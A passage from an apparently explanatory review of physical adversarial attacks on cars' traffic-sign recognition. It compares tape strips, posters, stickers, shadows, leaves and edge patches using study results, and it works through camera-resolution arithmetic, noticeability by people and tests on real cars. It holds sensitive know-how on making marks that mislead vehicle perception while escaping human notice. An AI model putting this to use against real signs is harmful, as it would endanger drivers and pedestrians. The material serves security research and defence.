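Now suppose somebody covers the same sign with a pattern of black and white squares, each 1 cm wide. At 30 m, each camera pixel takes in nearly five squares and records mid-grey. The pattern covers almost 500 times the area of the tape, but the classifier receives a nearly plain grey sign. The car would have to come within about 14 m before each square filled a pixel.

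Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, when they adapted RP2 to attack detectors. The original size penalty produced very pixelated patterns, which worked less well as the camera moved away. They replaced it with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A plain black block of 4 by 4 pixels has a total variation of zero, while a black-and-white checkerboard of the same size has a total variation of 24, because all 24 pairs of neighbours differ by 1. Halving the resolution leaves the block black but turns the checkerboard grey. The new penalty gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away, though the team doesn't say how much farther.

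Later evidence for smoothing is mixed. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed patches that make detectors overlook many kinds of objects, then tested the attack without the total variation term, which smooths the patch. The attack became clearly weaker against one detector, Faster R-CNN, whose average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) rose from 29% to 38%. For the other two detectors, average precision changed by less than two points. The comparison used digital images, so it doesn't show how printing or photographing would affect the rougher patches.

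A large mark can avoid the problem by using coarse shapes. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that recognition systems take for traffic signs. Across various distances, angles and light conditions, the pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time, about 4.9 times as often as an older attack that adjusted individual pixels. Lost detail may explain part of this gap, but the team attributes the older attack's weakness to patterns that fit one model too closely.

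### Printing and sticking

Even with RP2's printability score, a colour may print differently from how it looks on the screen. Such errors matter most for subtle changes. If white paint registers as 0.8 in the picture and the attack needs a certain pixel at 0.7, a printing error of 0.1 can cancel the change or double it. If black tape on the same paint registers as 0.2 instead of the expected 0.1, the change shrinks from 0.7 to 0.6, and most of the effect remains.

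Placing a mark by hand causes different errors. If the strip is 1 cm too far along its length, four fifths of it still covers the intended area, but less than half does if it is 1 cm too high, because the tape is only 1.9 cm wide. A poster is easier to place than a strip or a set of stickers because its edge only has to match the edge of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues positioned two stickers on a stop sign by printing the whole sign at full size, cutting the stickers out and using the rest of the print as a stencil.

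### Angle, blur and compression

When a camera views a sign from the side, the sign's apparent width is multiplied by the cosine of the viewing angle. At 60 degrees the width halves, so the two-inch strip at 30 m is 1.2 pixels long. The squares in the fine pattern also become half as wide, and the car would have to come within 7 m for each square to fill a pixel.

Researchers often test how a patch performs from different angles by distorting a flat picture, which can be misleading. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead built three-dimensional models of real scenes from photographs, added a patch to an object in each model, and rendered it from many positions. They checked the method against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Success rates in the renderings were 99.3% consistent with those in the photographs, compared with 93.5% for patches pasted into flat pictures. In close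 views from the side, pasting could predict a high success rate even though the real patch almost never worked.

Across 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that patches often failed outside a narrow range of views around the one used to make them. Including perspective changes in the calculation widened that range. The printability score and total variation mainly affected how printable or smooth the patch was. This seems to conflict with the stop-sign experiments, where smoothing increased the distance at which the attack worked, but a rendered scene involves no printer, and the effect of smoothing probably depends on how rough the pattern was initially.

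The range of simulated views can be small. While computing their edge patches, Ji and colleagues rotated the picture by up to 15 degrees, changed its size by up to 10%, and changed its brightness by up to 20%. A real sign grows sixfold in the camera's picture as the camera moves from 60 m away to 10 m away. Cropping and resizing undo most of that growth, but they can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

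Motion blur is worst when the car is close. If the shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds at 30 mph, the car moves 13 cm during the exposure. For a sign 3 m to the side, this smears the image sideways by the equivalent of about 1.3 cm on the sign's surface when the car is 30 m away, and 4 cm when it is 10 m away. A horizontal strip 5 cm long keeps a dark centre even at 10 m, because the smear runs along it. Squares 1 cm wide blend into grey, so blur can hide a fine pattern at the distance where the camera has enough pixels to show it.

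Compression also removes fine detail first. JPEG, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and usually rounds off the fine ones most. At 30 m the whole sign is three or four blocks wide. The strip would lose some sharpness at its edges, but the fine pattern could vanish even if the lens had captured it.

### Light, glare and weather

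Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured how much lighting affects a patch's success. They took 14,651 signs from real street photographs and digitally added patches that matched each sign's perspective and lighting. To match the lighting, they multiplied the patch's pixel values by one number to set the contrast and added another to set the brightness. Without this step, the patches' success rate rose by 14 percentage points against the detector Faster R-CNN and by 23 against another, YOLOF. Simplifying the perspective made much less difference. Experiments that paste patches at full brightness therefore overstate how well the patches work.

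Black tape should still work fairly well in dim light. If the light halves the sign's contrast, the tape and the printed digits fade equally, so the tape still looks like part of a digit. Headlights may even help, because the white surface of a road sign reflects them strongly and ordinary tape does not. A paper poster would cover the reflective surface and could look unusually dull at night. Direct glare is riskier for tape, since a shiny strip that reflects the sun can appear white.

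Recent tests under different conditions mostly concern people, not signs. *AdvSerial* and a study of defences both found that strong light weakened patches:

- *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against pedestrian detectors from 8 to 12 m in sun, rain, fog and at night. The attack was strongest in poor visibility. On a sunny day, reflections limited its success, though it still lowered the detector's average precision from 71% to about 46%.
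- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 phone pictures of a printed patch. The detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m, and the patch also became less effective in brighter light.

Fog and darkness make detectors miss objects without patches too, so a weaker patch may be enough to push an already weak detection below the threshold. Neither result therefore shows that bad weather generally favours an attacker.

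A simulation by researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, has the same problem. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, changed the contrast, texture and colour of a stop sign and recorded the average confidence of five detectors as a simulated car approached:

| Distance | Clear weather | Sun in front of the car | Dense fog, low sun |
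|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6 m | Not stated | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 25.6 m | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 19.6 m | 0.60 | 0.82 | Not stated |
| 16.6 m | 0.42 | 0.40 | Not stated |

Glare made little consistent difference. The team describes the sun as directly in front of the car but set it 10 degrees below the horizon, which it treats as night elsewhere in the study, so the test may have involved little glare. In fog, the detectors found the altered sign with confidence only at 11 to 12 m. One of the five, YOLOv8, also got worse at finding unobstructed signs as the fog thickened, so the alteration can't be the only cause of the poor detection.

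In clear weather, the confidence in the altered sign was about 0.65 from 44 to 35 m and fell to 0.15 at 32 m. An attack that works at one distance can therefore fail a few metres closer or farther away. The simulator doesn't reproduce motion blur, so real pictures taken from a moving car would probably vary even more.

### Cropping and finding the sign

A detector rarely draws a perfect box around a sign, so a sticker may land on different pixels from those it was designed for. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures at random, their stickers produced the intended answer less often, but LISA-CNN still misread the sign in 90% of the pictures and GTSRB-CNN in all of them.

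Either error could be dangerous for a driver, but an attacker who wants the display to show 85 needs that exact reading. A plain strip next to a 3 moves with the digit when the crop shifts, so it should be less sensitive to cropping than a pattern that depends on the exact colour of each pixel.

The detector is a greater obstacle for large marks. If a mark hides so much of a sign that the detector misses the sign, the classifier never receives a crop to misread. That works for someone who wants to hide the sign, but not for someone who wants the car to display a different speed limit.

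Blocking part of a sign can delay its detection, even without a computed pattern. In a real driving test by Vassilev and colleagues at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. The average confidence of the five detectors stayed near zero until the car was 19 m away, and passed 0.75 only shortly before 13 m. A large opaque sticker of any colour could plausibly have the same effect.

Hingun and colleagues tested a patch of 50 by 50 inches, larger than any of the signs. Three ordinary detectors missed or misclassified more than 99% of the signs. A version of one of them, DINO, that was trained against patches still got about a third right. It mostly confused signs of the same shape but different sizes, so the team suspects it relied on the outline alone. A two-inch strip leaves the outline and nearly everything else on the sign unchanged, so it has a good chance of getting past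 the detector.

### Posters and stickers on a stop sign

In the original RP2 experiments, Eykholt and colleagues tried to make LISA-CNN read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" using one large mark and two smaller sets of stickers. The large mark was a poster of a stop sign with subtly altered colours. One set of stickers was black and white, in the style of abstract art, and the other spelled LOVE and HATE like graffiti.

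The stationary tests used fifteen positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, the team fixed a phone to a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame.

| Mark | Stationary pictures | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 100% | 100% |
| Art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | 66.67% | Not reported |

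The largest mark did best, even though its changes were the faintest. This suggests that a subtle pattern can survive printing and distance, possibly because the classifier works on small pictures. Each pixel of a computed pattern therefore becomes a patch of colour about 2.4 cm wide on the poster, which a camera can still register from some way off.

The graffiti stickers failed in four of the five positions at 5 feet, and once at 10 feet from an angle of 30 degrees. From 15 feet outwards, they worked in all seven positions. The tests ended at 40 feet (12 m), where the assumed camera would still give a stop sign about 86 pixels, far more than the classifier uses. That is well short of the distance at which small marks would cover too few pixels to have an effect, so the better results from farther away don't contradict the pixel arithmetic.

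Angle can't fully explain the close failures either, since one of them was head-on. The team suspects that the stickers didn't line up with the computed regions, but didn't test this by moving them. Misplacement would also affect the distant views. The attack still worked there, but with confidences of only 54% to 70%, so a small additional change at close range may have undone it.

The art stickers had a larger margin in most views. At 10 feet and beyond, the classifier's confidence in "speed limit 45" was between 67% and 79%, except in one view from the side. The stickers' lower success rate in the drive-by test may come from the more distant frames, blur or cropping, but the published figures don't separate these causes. On GTSRB-CNN, similar stickers did slightly better in drive-by frames (87.5%) than in stationary pictures (80%), so movement doesn't always weaken an attack.

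All these results come from a few signs and very few drives, so the gap between 100% and 84.8% is fairly weak evidence, but nothing in the comparison favours the smaller marks.

### Hiding a stop sign from a detector

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) tested two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the RP2 experiments. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones, whether they had a poster or stickers. As the signs shrank in the picture, YOLO stopped finding them earlier than Faster R-CNN did.

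This was a fair objection to the idea that the same stickers would fool any system, but it does not reduce the threat to classifiers, because a misreading can reach the display only if the detector finds the sign. The stop sign was also the only type of road sign the detectors in this test could label, so they could not have output "speed limit 45".

RP2's developers then computed new marks to fool the second version of YOLO. In an early demonstration, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a self-driving car to brake safely.

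For the full experiment, Eykholt and colleagues compared a poster that covered the whole sign with two rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom. They filmed from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture, and counted the share of frames in which the detector failed to find a stop sign:

| Detector and place | Poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
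| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The team computed the marks using only YOLO, so the attacks on Faster R-CNN relied on transfer. Against YOLO indoors, the poster and the stickers did equally well. The poster did better than the stickers when the conditions or the detector changed. The nine-point gap for YOLO outdoors could partly be chance, because each figure comes from only several seconds of video, but the gaps for Faster R-CNN are harder to attribute to chance.

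The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was outside the picture. YOLO often detected the sign again as soon as one sticker began to disappear. The poster didn't have this weakness because some of its pattern was always in view. A single strip is even more vulnerable than the stickers, since a branch or the edge of the picture can hide all of it. If the edge of the picture also hides the first digit of the speed limit, though, the camera can't misread that digit.

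The team also noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could hide the pattern's detail, leaving only the sign's shape, main colours and lettering visible. When this happened, the detector found the sign. They suggested that an attack for such conditions would have to change these coarse features, for example by attaching pieces to the sign's outer edge to alter its apparent shape. Tape that makes a 3 look more like an 8 also changes a coarse feature, the lettering, but on a smaller scale.

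### What happens when only the size changes

A stop-sign poster and a few stickers differ in shape and pattern as well as in size. *REAP* offers a cleaner comparison. Hingun and colleagues used the same methods to compute patches of three sizes and added them to real photographs with signs of 100 types. They computed one patch for each type of sign, because an attacker could then print it once and use it in many places. The figures are the percentages of signs that each detector missed or misclassified:

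| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two, each 10 by 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Every increase in patch size made the attack more successful against all three detectors. Even the smallest patch has about 67 times the area of McAfee's tape, yet it raised the detectors' error rates by only 11 to 18 percentage points over their rates on clean signs.

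In a second set of tests, the team sorted the signs into 11 groups by shape and size, and compared how well each patch size worked on real street photographs and in a simpler test that used drawings of signs pasted onto random backgrounds. Against Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on 73.1% of the drawings but only 39.2% of the real signs, a loss of almost half its successes. The largest fell from 99.6% to 82.0%, a loss of less than a fifth. The other two ordinary detectors showed the same pattern.

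The strongest evidence against the idea that small marks survive real conditions better is that a large patch can push the score far past the point where the answer changes. Dim light or an awkward angle can then weaken the effect without undoing the attack. A small patch that only just works on a clean drawing can fail if its effect weakens even slightly.

What matters is partly the share of the sign that the patch covers. The three groups of rectangular signs had the same 10-inch patch on them:

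| Assumed size of the sign | Share covered | Success against Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 46 by 61 cm | 23% | 62.0% |
| 76 by 92 cm | 9% | 34.0% |
| 92 by 122 cm | 6% | 10.2% |

The patch is the same physical size in each row, so the decline probably doesn't come from a lack of pixels. The share isn't the only factor, though. The same patch succeeded on 27.7% of octagonal signs but 6.1% of large diamond-shaped ones, although both groups had an assumed width of 92 cm.

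*REAP* leaves the question open for plain tape. Its patches are multicoloured, and each has to work on many signs. In the 11-group test, a misreading of 35 as 85 wouldn't count as a success, because both signs belong to the same group. The experiments measure how well patches of different sizes hide a sign or disguise its shape, whereas McAfee's tape changed one digit.

### Where a small strip has the advantage

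Larger marks usually win, both in the RP2 tests and in *REAP*. None of these experiments compared a two-inch strip with a poster on the same speed limit sign, so the case for the strip rests on the pixel arithmetic and on the way each stage treats detail. It is strongest when several conditions hold together:

- The attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and the two signs differ in only one small place. A strip beside the 3 changes the evidence there and leaves the 5, the words and the outline to support a reading of 85.
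- The larger mark depends on fine texture or exact colours, and the car reads the sign from too far away, or in too poor a light, to register them.
- The larger mark covers so much of the sign that the detector no longer finds it.
- The strip is at least one or two pixels long when the car reads the sign, has strong contrast with the background, and stays fully in view.

McAfee's tape fits the first condition well. With the assumed camera, it would also be large enough once the car was within about 35 m. It would probably have worked from farther away if it had been longer and wider, as long as it stayed within the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. Etim and Szefer's large white rectangles often did worse than smaller ones, which suggests that a plain sticker can become less effective when it extends beyond the area where its colour helps.

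## The trade-off between being unnoticed and being reliable

Larger patches generally fool detectors more often, but people are also more likely to spot them and have them removed. Researchers have measured the success rates of attacks far more carefully than whether anyone notices them.

### Measuring noticeability

The simplest measure is the share of the sign that a mark covers, but it doesn't account for colour. The mean absolute error does so by averaging the change in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. If McAfee's tape turned 0.21% of a sign from pure white to pure black, the error would be 0.0021 × 255, or about 0.5. Darkening the whole sign by one level would give a larger error of 1, even though nobody could see that change and the tape is visible.

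Similarity scores compare patterns instead of single pixels. The best known, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across two pictures and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1. Ji and colleagues used SSIM to compare their edge patches with older attacks. The edge patches scored 0.929, compared with 0.783 for an attack that changes pixels across the whole picture, but a conventional square patch scored higher, at 0.959. The square covered only 3.5% of the picture, so the unchanged area raised its average however much the square stood out.

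Colour difference, written ΔE, is closer to human vision. It is the distance between two colours in a system with one scale for lightness, from 0 to 100, and two for hue. On the scale Ji's team use, people can't see differences below 1, clearly notice those above 10, and see completely different colours from 49 upwards. The team's method penalises a patch only if its average colour differs from the surrounding area by more than 12, so a patch can be clearly noticeable on that scale without being penalised.

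None of these numbers shows whether a driver would notice a mark. Only asking people can do that.

### Measuring reliability

Researchers usually measure reliability as the success rate over a set of distances and angles, but one average can hide large differences. For example, Ma and colleagues made fake signs with an image generator. Their fake stop sign fooled a detector in 85.4% of video frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while their fake speed limit sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

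An attack is also less reliable if the wrong answer changes from frame to frame. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast shadows on signs with a flashlight and filmed them while walking closer. The classifier misread a 35 mph sign in 95% of the frames, but read it as 30, the most common wrong answer, in only 71%.

Repeated trials show whether an attack works more than once. Ma's team drove two commercial cars past their fake signs ten times in each scenario, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory of earlier signs. The overall success rate was 97%.

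### Changes people can't see and changes they ignore

A mark can go unnoticed because it is too faint to see, or because people see it and think nothing of it. Shadows are the second kind. In 400 photographs that Zhong's team analysed, shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of unshaded ones. Such a shadow lowers the lightness of pure white paint from 100 to 43. That difference of 57 counts as a completely different colour on the scale above, yet drivers pass shaded signs every day without thinking about the shadows.

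Whether people ignore a mark they can see depends on whether it seems to have an ordinary cause, not on its colour difference or similarity scores. What seems ordinary varies with the place, the season and the viewer. Graffiti is less surprising in a city than on a remote road, and an autumn leaf would look odd in June. Drivers may ignore graffiti that a maintenance crew would report, and the crew might then replace the sign.

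### How the size penalty trades one for the other

Eykholt and colleagues' method, RP2, minimises a sum that includes λ times the size of the change to the sign. Raising λ makes the change fainter but less reliable at fooling the classifier.

Suppose a classifier chooses between a sign's correct type and the attacker's chosen wrong one. A white area on the sign can change by an amount *d*, from 0 (still white) to 1 (black). The wrong type's score minus the correct type's score is −2 + 6*d*, so a change of more than a third gives the wrong answer. The attacker minimises λ*d* plus the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the wrong answer:

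| λ | Best change *d* | Confidence in the wrong answer | Confidence if the camera registers only 70% of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 90% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 75% | 54% |
| 2.4 | 0.40 | 60% | 42% |
| 3.3 | 0.30 | 45% | 32% |

The attack works when the confidence is above 50%. At a λ of 2.4 it still works on a perfect picture but fails in poor light, and at 3.3 it fails everywhere. RP2 averages the loss over many views, which favours stronger changes, but a large enough λ still outweighs this.

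Eykholt's team raised λ to make the altered arrow on their Right Turn sign as subtle as possible, and allowed changes only within the arrow. The poster looked like a sign with a faded arrow. LISA-CNN gave the intended answer, "stop", in 11 of 15 views (73.33%) and misread the sign as some other sign in the remaining four.

The faint change caused an error in every view, but it gave the attacker less control over which error. In the 11 successful views, the average confidence in "stop" was only 32%, compared with 81% for the team's poster of an altered stop sign. From 5 feet away at 30 degrees, "stop" and "yield" were tied at 13%. The correct answer, "right turn", was among the top two in only two views, and never above 11%. In three of the four failures, the classifier answered "added lane", which is a warning sign like "right turn". The team suspects that warning signs look so alike that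 small changes are enough to make the classifier confuse them.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because the two posters also differed in the sign, the intended answer and the area that could change. The team reports no second value of λ for the arrow, so the test doesn't show how much more reliable a slightly stronger arrow would have been.

### Why a camera sets a lower limit

An attacker can fade a mark only so far, because the camera still has to register it. A typical camera picture has 256 levels of brightness per colour. A change smaller than one level is mostly lost in rounding, and sensor noise and compression can hide a change of several levels. Dim light shrinks the change.

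Making the mark smaller instead of fainter has a similar limit. At 30 m, a person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about 0.9 cm apart, while each pixel of the camera assumed earlier covers 2.2 cm of the sign. An attentive driver could therefore see a high-contrast mark that fills even one pixel, so the attacker has to rely on drivers not looking closely or not caring.

The limit applies to marks that the camera and the driver see at the same wavelengths. The infrared projections by Zimmer and colleagues avoid it.

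### Patches along the edge

Ji's team tried to avoid the trade-off by moving the patch instead of fading it. Their method, TSEP-Attack (December 2025), leaves the number or symbol untouched and alters a ring along the sign's outline. The ring's width is 4% of the picture's shorter side, and it covers less than 10% of the picture on average. A neural network generates the pattern and first learns to match the colour of the surroundings. Training penalises mismatched texture only once the colour difference falls to about 12, because fine texture hardly matters while the colour is obviously wrong.

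An experiment by Ma's team gives the idea some indirect support. They generated pictures of stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people. People recognised the sign 19% of the time when the word STOP was missing and 35% of the time when the octagonal shape was missing. The detector showed the opposite pattern, recognising 82% of signs without the word and 62% without the shape. If people mainly read the middle of a sign and models depend more on its outline, the edge is a sensible place to attack. But the experiment did not test whether people notice a strange border.

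Ji's team tested the patches on four classifiers trained on Chinese signs. Any wrong answer counted as a success:

| Classifier | Digital patch made for this classifier, best result | Printed patch made for GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 51.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.0% | 43.3% |

In digital transfer tests, patches made for one classifier fooled another up to 74.0% of the time, though patches made for the other three rarely worked on GTSRB-CNN. For the printed test, the team chose the patches that had transferred best, so the last three figures in the right-hand column probably overstate the attack's success slightly.

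The printed test was also easier than a road test would be. The team printed whole pictures of altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 m away, at angles of up to 15 degrees. If a 60 cm sign is printed 20 cm wide, 1.5 m from the paper corresponds to 4.5 m from the real sign. At that distance, a roadside sign would already be outside the assumed camera's view. Even over this short range, the attack succeeded less often as distance increased. On the real sign, the ring would be about 2.4 cm wide, or roughly one pixel at 30 m, so the camera probably wouldn't capture its carefully matched texture.

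Using only the sign's edge doesn't remove the trade-off either. When the team tried rings of 2%, 4% and 6%, the wider ones worked better but hid more of the sign. They chose 4% partly by judging sample pictures themselves, and left studies with other people for future work.

### Shadows and leaves

Zhong's team used triangular shadows. Their program, which has access only to the classifier's confidence scores, tries many triangles, moves them towards the best ones found so far, and stops when the classifier misreads the sign. The search took about 91 attempts per picture on LISA-CNN and 127 on GTSRB-CNN.

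The team repeated the digital test with shadows of different strengths. The percentages in the first column are the lightness that remains in the shaded area, so the shadow gets fainter further down:

| Remaining lightness | Success on LISA-CNN | Success on GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 97.4% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| 43% (average real shadow) | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 96.0% | 87.2% |
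| 60% | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 70% | 72.7% | 66.7% |

Fainter shadows are harder to notice but fool the classifier less often. Weakening a very dark shadow to an average one lowers the attack's success rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but weakening it further to 70% lowers the rate by another 24 to 26. Using nine-sided polygons instead of triangles raised the success rate on GTSRB-CNN from 90.8% to 97.6%, but the team kept to triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural.

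In an outdoor test, a piece of cardboard cast a shadow on a 25 mph sign while a camera moving toward it recorded 220 frames. The classifier misread the sign in every frame, and read it as 35 mph in 95.9% of them. The test covered only one sign in one film, and a person marked the sign's position in each frame. The attack also needs a single strong source of light, and the cardboard may attract more attention than its shadow.

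A shadow moves with the sun, so people can see it in the wrong place only for a limited time. In a simulation with cardboard fixed one metre from a German 30 km/h sign, the classifier classified the sign as 80 km/h for about two minutes in the morning, then as 20 km/h for 46 seconds, and was correct the rest of the time.

Leaves on a sign can also look innocent. Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, digitally placed a maple, oak or poplar leaf on pictures of five American signs and searched for the position, size and rotation that made LISA-CNN most confident in a wrong answer. The classifier misread 10 of the 15 sign-and-leaf combinations. All three leaves worked on the merge sign, with confidences of about 97%, but only the maple leaf worked on the stop sign and none worked on the yield sign.

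The search allowed leaf sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area. On a stop sign 76 cm across, the leaf would fit in a square between 22 and 49 cm wide. Some maple leaves reach 22 cm, but one nearly half a metre wide would look suspicious. Etim doesn't give the sizes of the successful leaves, so readers can't tell how many were believable. Etim also didn't test real leaves, which curl as they dry and can blow away.

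### What people have been asked

None of these experiments with graffiti-like stickers, edge patches, shadows or leaves tested whether people notice the change. McAfee's remark about people who saw the tape is no substitute for such a test. The controlled studies that exist are mostly of related problems.

The largest study with a clear question about appearance is by Ma's team, who showed 121 people pictures of fake stop signs made with several methods. They asked whether the picture contained a real stop sign, and then asked, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" For the team's own pictures, 21% said yes to the first question and 41% to the second. For three older attacks, between 12% and 18% said yes to the second. With 121 people, the uncertainty is about 9 percentage points either way, so the improvement is real, but most participants still found the pictures unlikely.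 Participants also had time to look, and they were judging pictures that imitate a sign rather than a real sign with something stuck on it.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) comes closer to the driver's situation. In its study, 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and watched camera videos with patches computed at different values of the size penalty λ. The researchers asked whether they saw anything abnormal that would make them take control. The patches were nearly imperceptible at λ values of 0.01 and 0.001. This links the size penalty to what people notice, but the patches were in the video, not on a road sign.

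*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) has the most useful study design for testing whether people notice stickers, although it concerns traffic cones. Online participants saw a normal cone, one with an adversarial shape and two broken ones, and picked the one with the most anomalous shape, or none. The adversarial cone seemed less suspicious than some of the broken ones. A similar study could mix stickered signs with signs that have ordinary graffiti, dirt or repairs. If people reported 40% of the stickered signs and 35% of the others, the stickers would hardly stand out.

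Several other studies examine what people believe about the car. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues used a manipulated stop sign in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, and Garcia, Chen and colleagues used original, attacked and scrambled pictures of signs. According to *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (2021), earlier work had found that drivers overestimate AI's ability to recognise a manipulated stop sign. A driver may therefore notice a sticker and still do nothing, trusting the car to read the sign. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether explanations make drivers more aware of attacks and better at taking control.

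It is therefore still an assumption that people ignore stickers shaped like graffiti, overlook patches at the edge or blame leaves on the wind. All three are plausible for a driver passing at speed, but a sticker stays up for days, and it takes only one person to notice and report it. If 1% of passers-by notice it, the chance that nobody has noticed is 37% after 100 people and about 0.004% after 1,000. Even if none of the 30 participants in a study noticed the sticker, that would only show that the share of people who notice it is probably below 10%.

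### Plotting the trade-off

A fair plot needs several marks that differ in as little as possible apart from size:

1. Choose one sign, one classifier, one wrong answer and one set of distances, angles and light conditions.
2. Set several limits on the area, such as 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the sign.
3. For each limit, find the best mark that is no larger, make it, and measure its success rate in new photographs.
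4. Show the same marks to people, mixed with ordinarily worn signs, and record how much more often they report the altered ones.
5. Plot the success rate against the area, and then against the share of people who noticed, with the uncertainty of each point.

A size limit of 2% also allows every smaller mark, so the best possible success rate can't fall as the limit rises. If measured success falls as the marks get larger, as it did with Etim and Szefer's large white rectangles, the smaller mark is the better choice. Success plotted against how noticeable the marks are may have a different shape, because a large mark that looks like a repair could attract less attention than a small black strip.

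Results from different studies don't fall on one trade-off curve, because a better method can make an attack both harder to notice and more reliable. In digital tests on eight detectors, the fake stop signs by Ma's team had an average success rate of 82.7%, compared with 15.3% for an older image-generator attack. More than twice as many people also found the team's signs likely to appear in daily life.

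Selection is another problem. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* used signs with a range of perturbation strengths in its track test, but they were picked by hand from a few dozen that had done well in earlier tests. A curve fitted to these results would overstate how reliable the attack is at each strength.

A single reported success gives even less information, because one misreading in one trial is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any true success rate above 5%. McAfee's tape covered roughly 0.2% of the sign, but its success rate and the share of people who would notice it are unknown. Even an exact success rate would not show whether a strip half as long would work nearly as well or hardly at all.

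## From one misread image to a misled car, and the defences in between

Most of the success rates cited so far come from testing models on single images. A car's traffic-sign recognition system captures a sign in many frames, discards some of the readings, and may compare the result with other information. Wang and colleagues tested complete systems by driving four recent cars past altered signs, and the attacks worked far less often than you would expect from the papers that introduced them.

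### Hiding signs from four recent cars

The cars were 2023 and 2024 models. One read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, which gave the team five functions to attack. They rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, as sticker patches that hide a sign from a detector. They computed each attack once on the detector YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and function.

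The team put stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking garage and drove each car towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

All four cars displayed the clean signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also displayed the altered sign in all three runs. The other two combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and both involved the stop-sign function of the car that read both types. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

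The gap probably isn't due to poor copies of the attacks. On the detectors from the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals. The published transfer rates also didn't predict which attack would work on a car. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from one car every time. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

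With only three runs, three failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on such cars. Wang's team estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that one model represents all the models its brand sells.

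### Signs that a car has already stored

The team suspect that a design they call spatial memorization is a major reason for the failures. Once a car with this design has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past.

To test whether cars store signs they have seen, the researchers showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign every time, whereas ordinary tracking software usually drops an object after three seconds at most. Storing the sign makes sense for speed limits, because a new limit applies only from the sign onwards. The three cars that read speed limits displayed the number only when they were halfway past the sign.

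This makes it harder to hide a sign, since the camera needs to recognise it only once. Call any short stretch of the approach in which the camera could recognise and store a sign a detection moment. An attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every one of these moments. Someone who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there, for example by putting up a misleading poster, has to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chances over *n* moments are:

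- hiding a sign: *p*ⁿ
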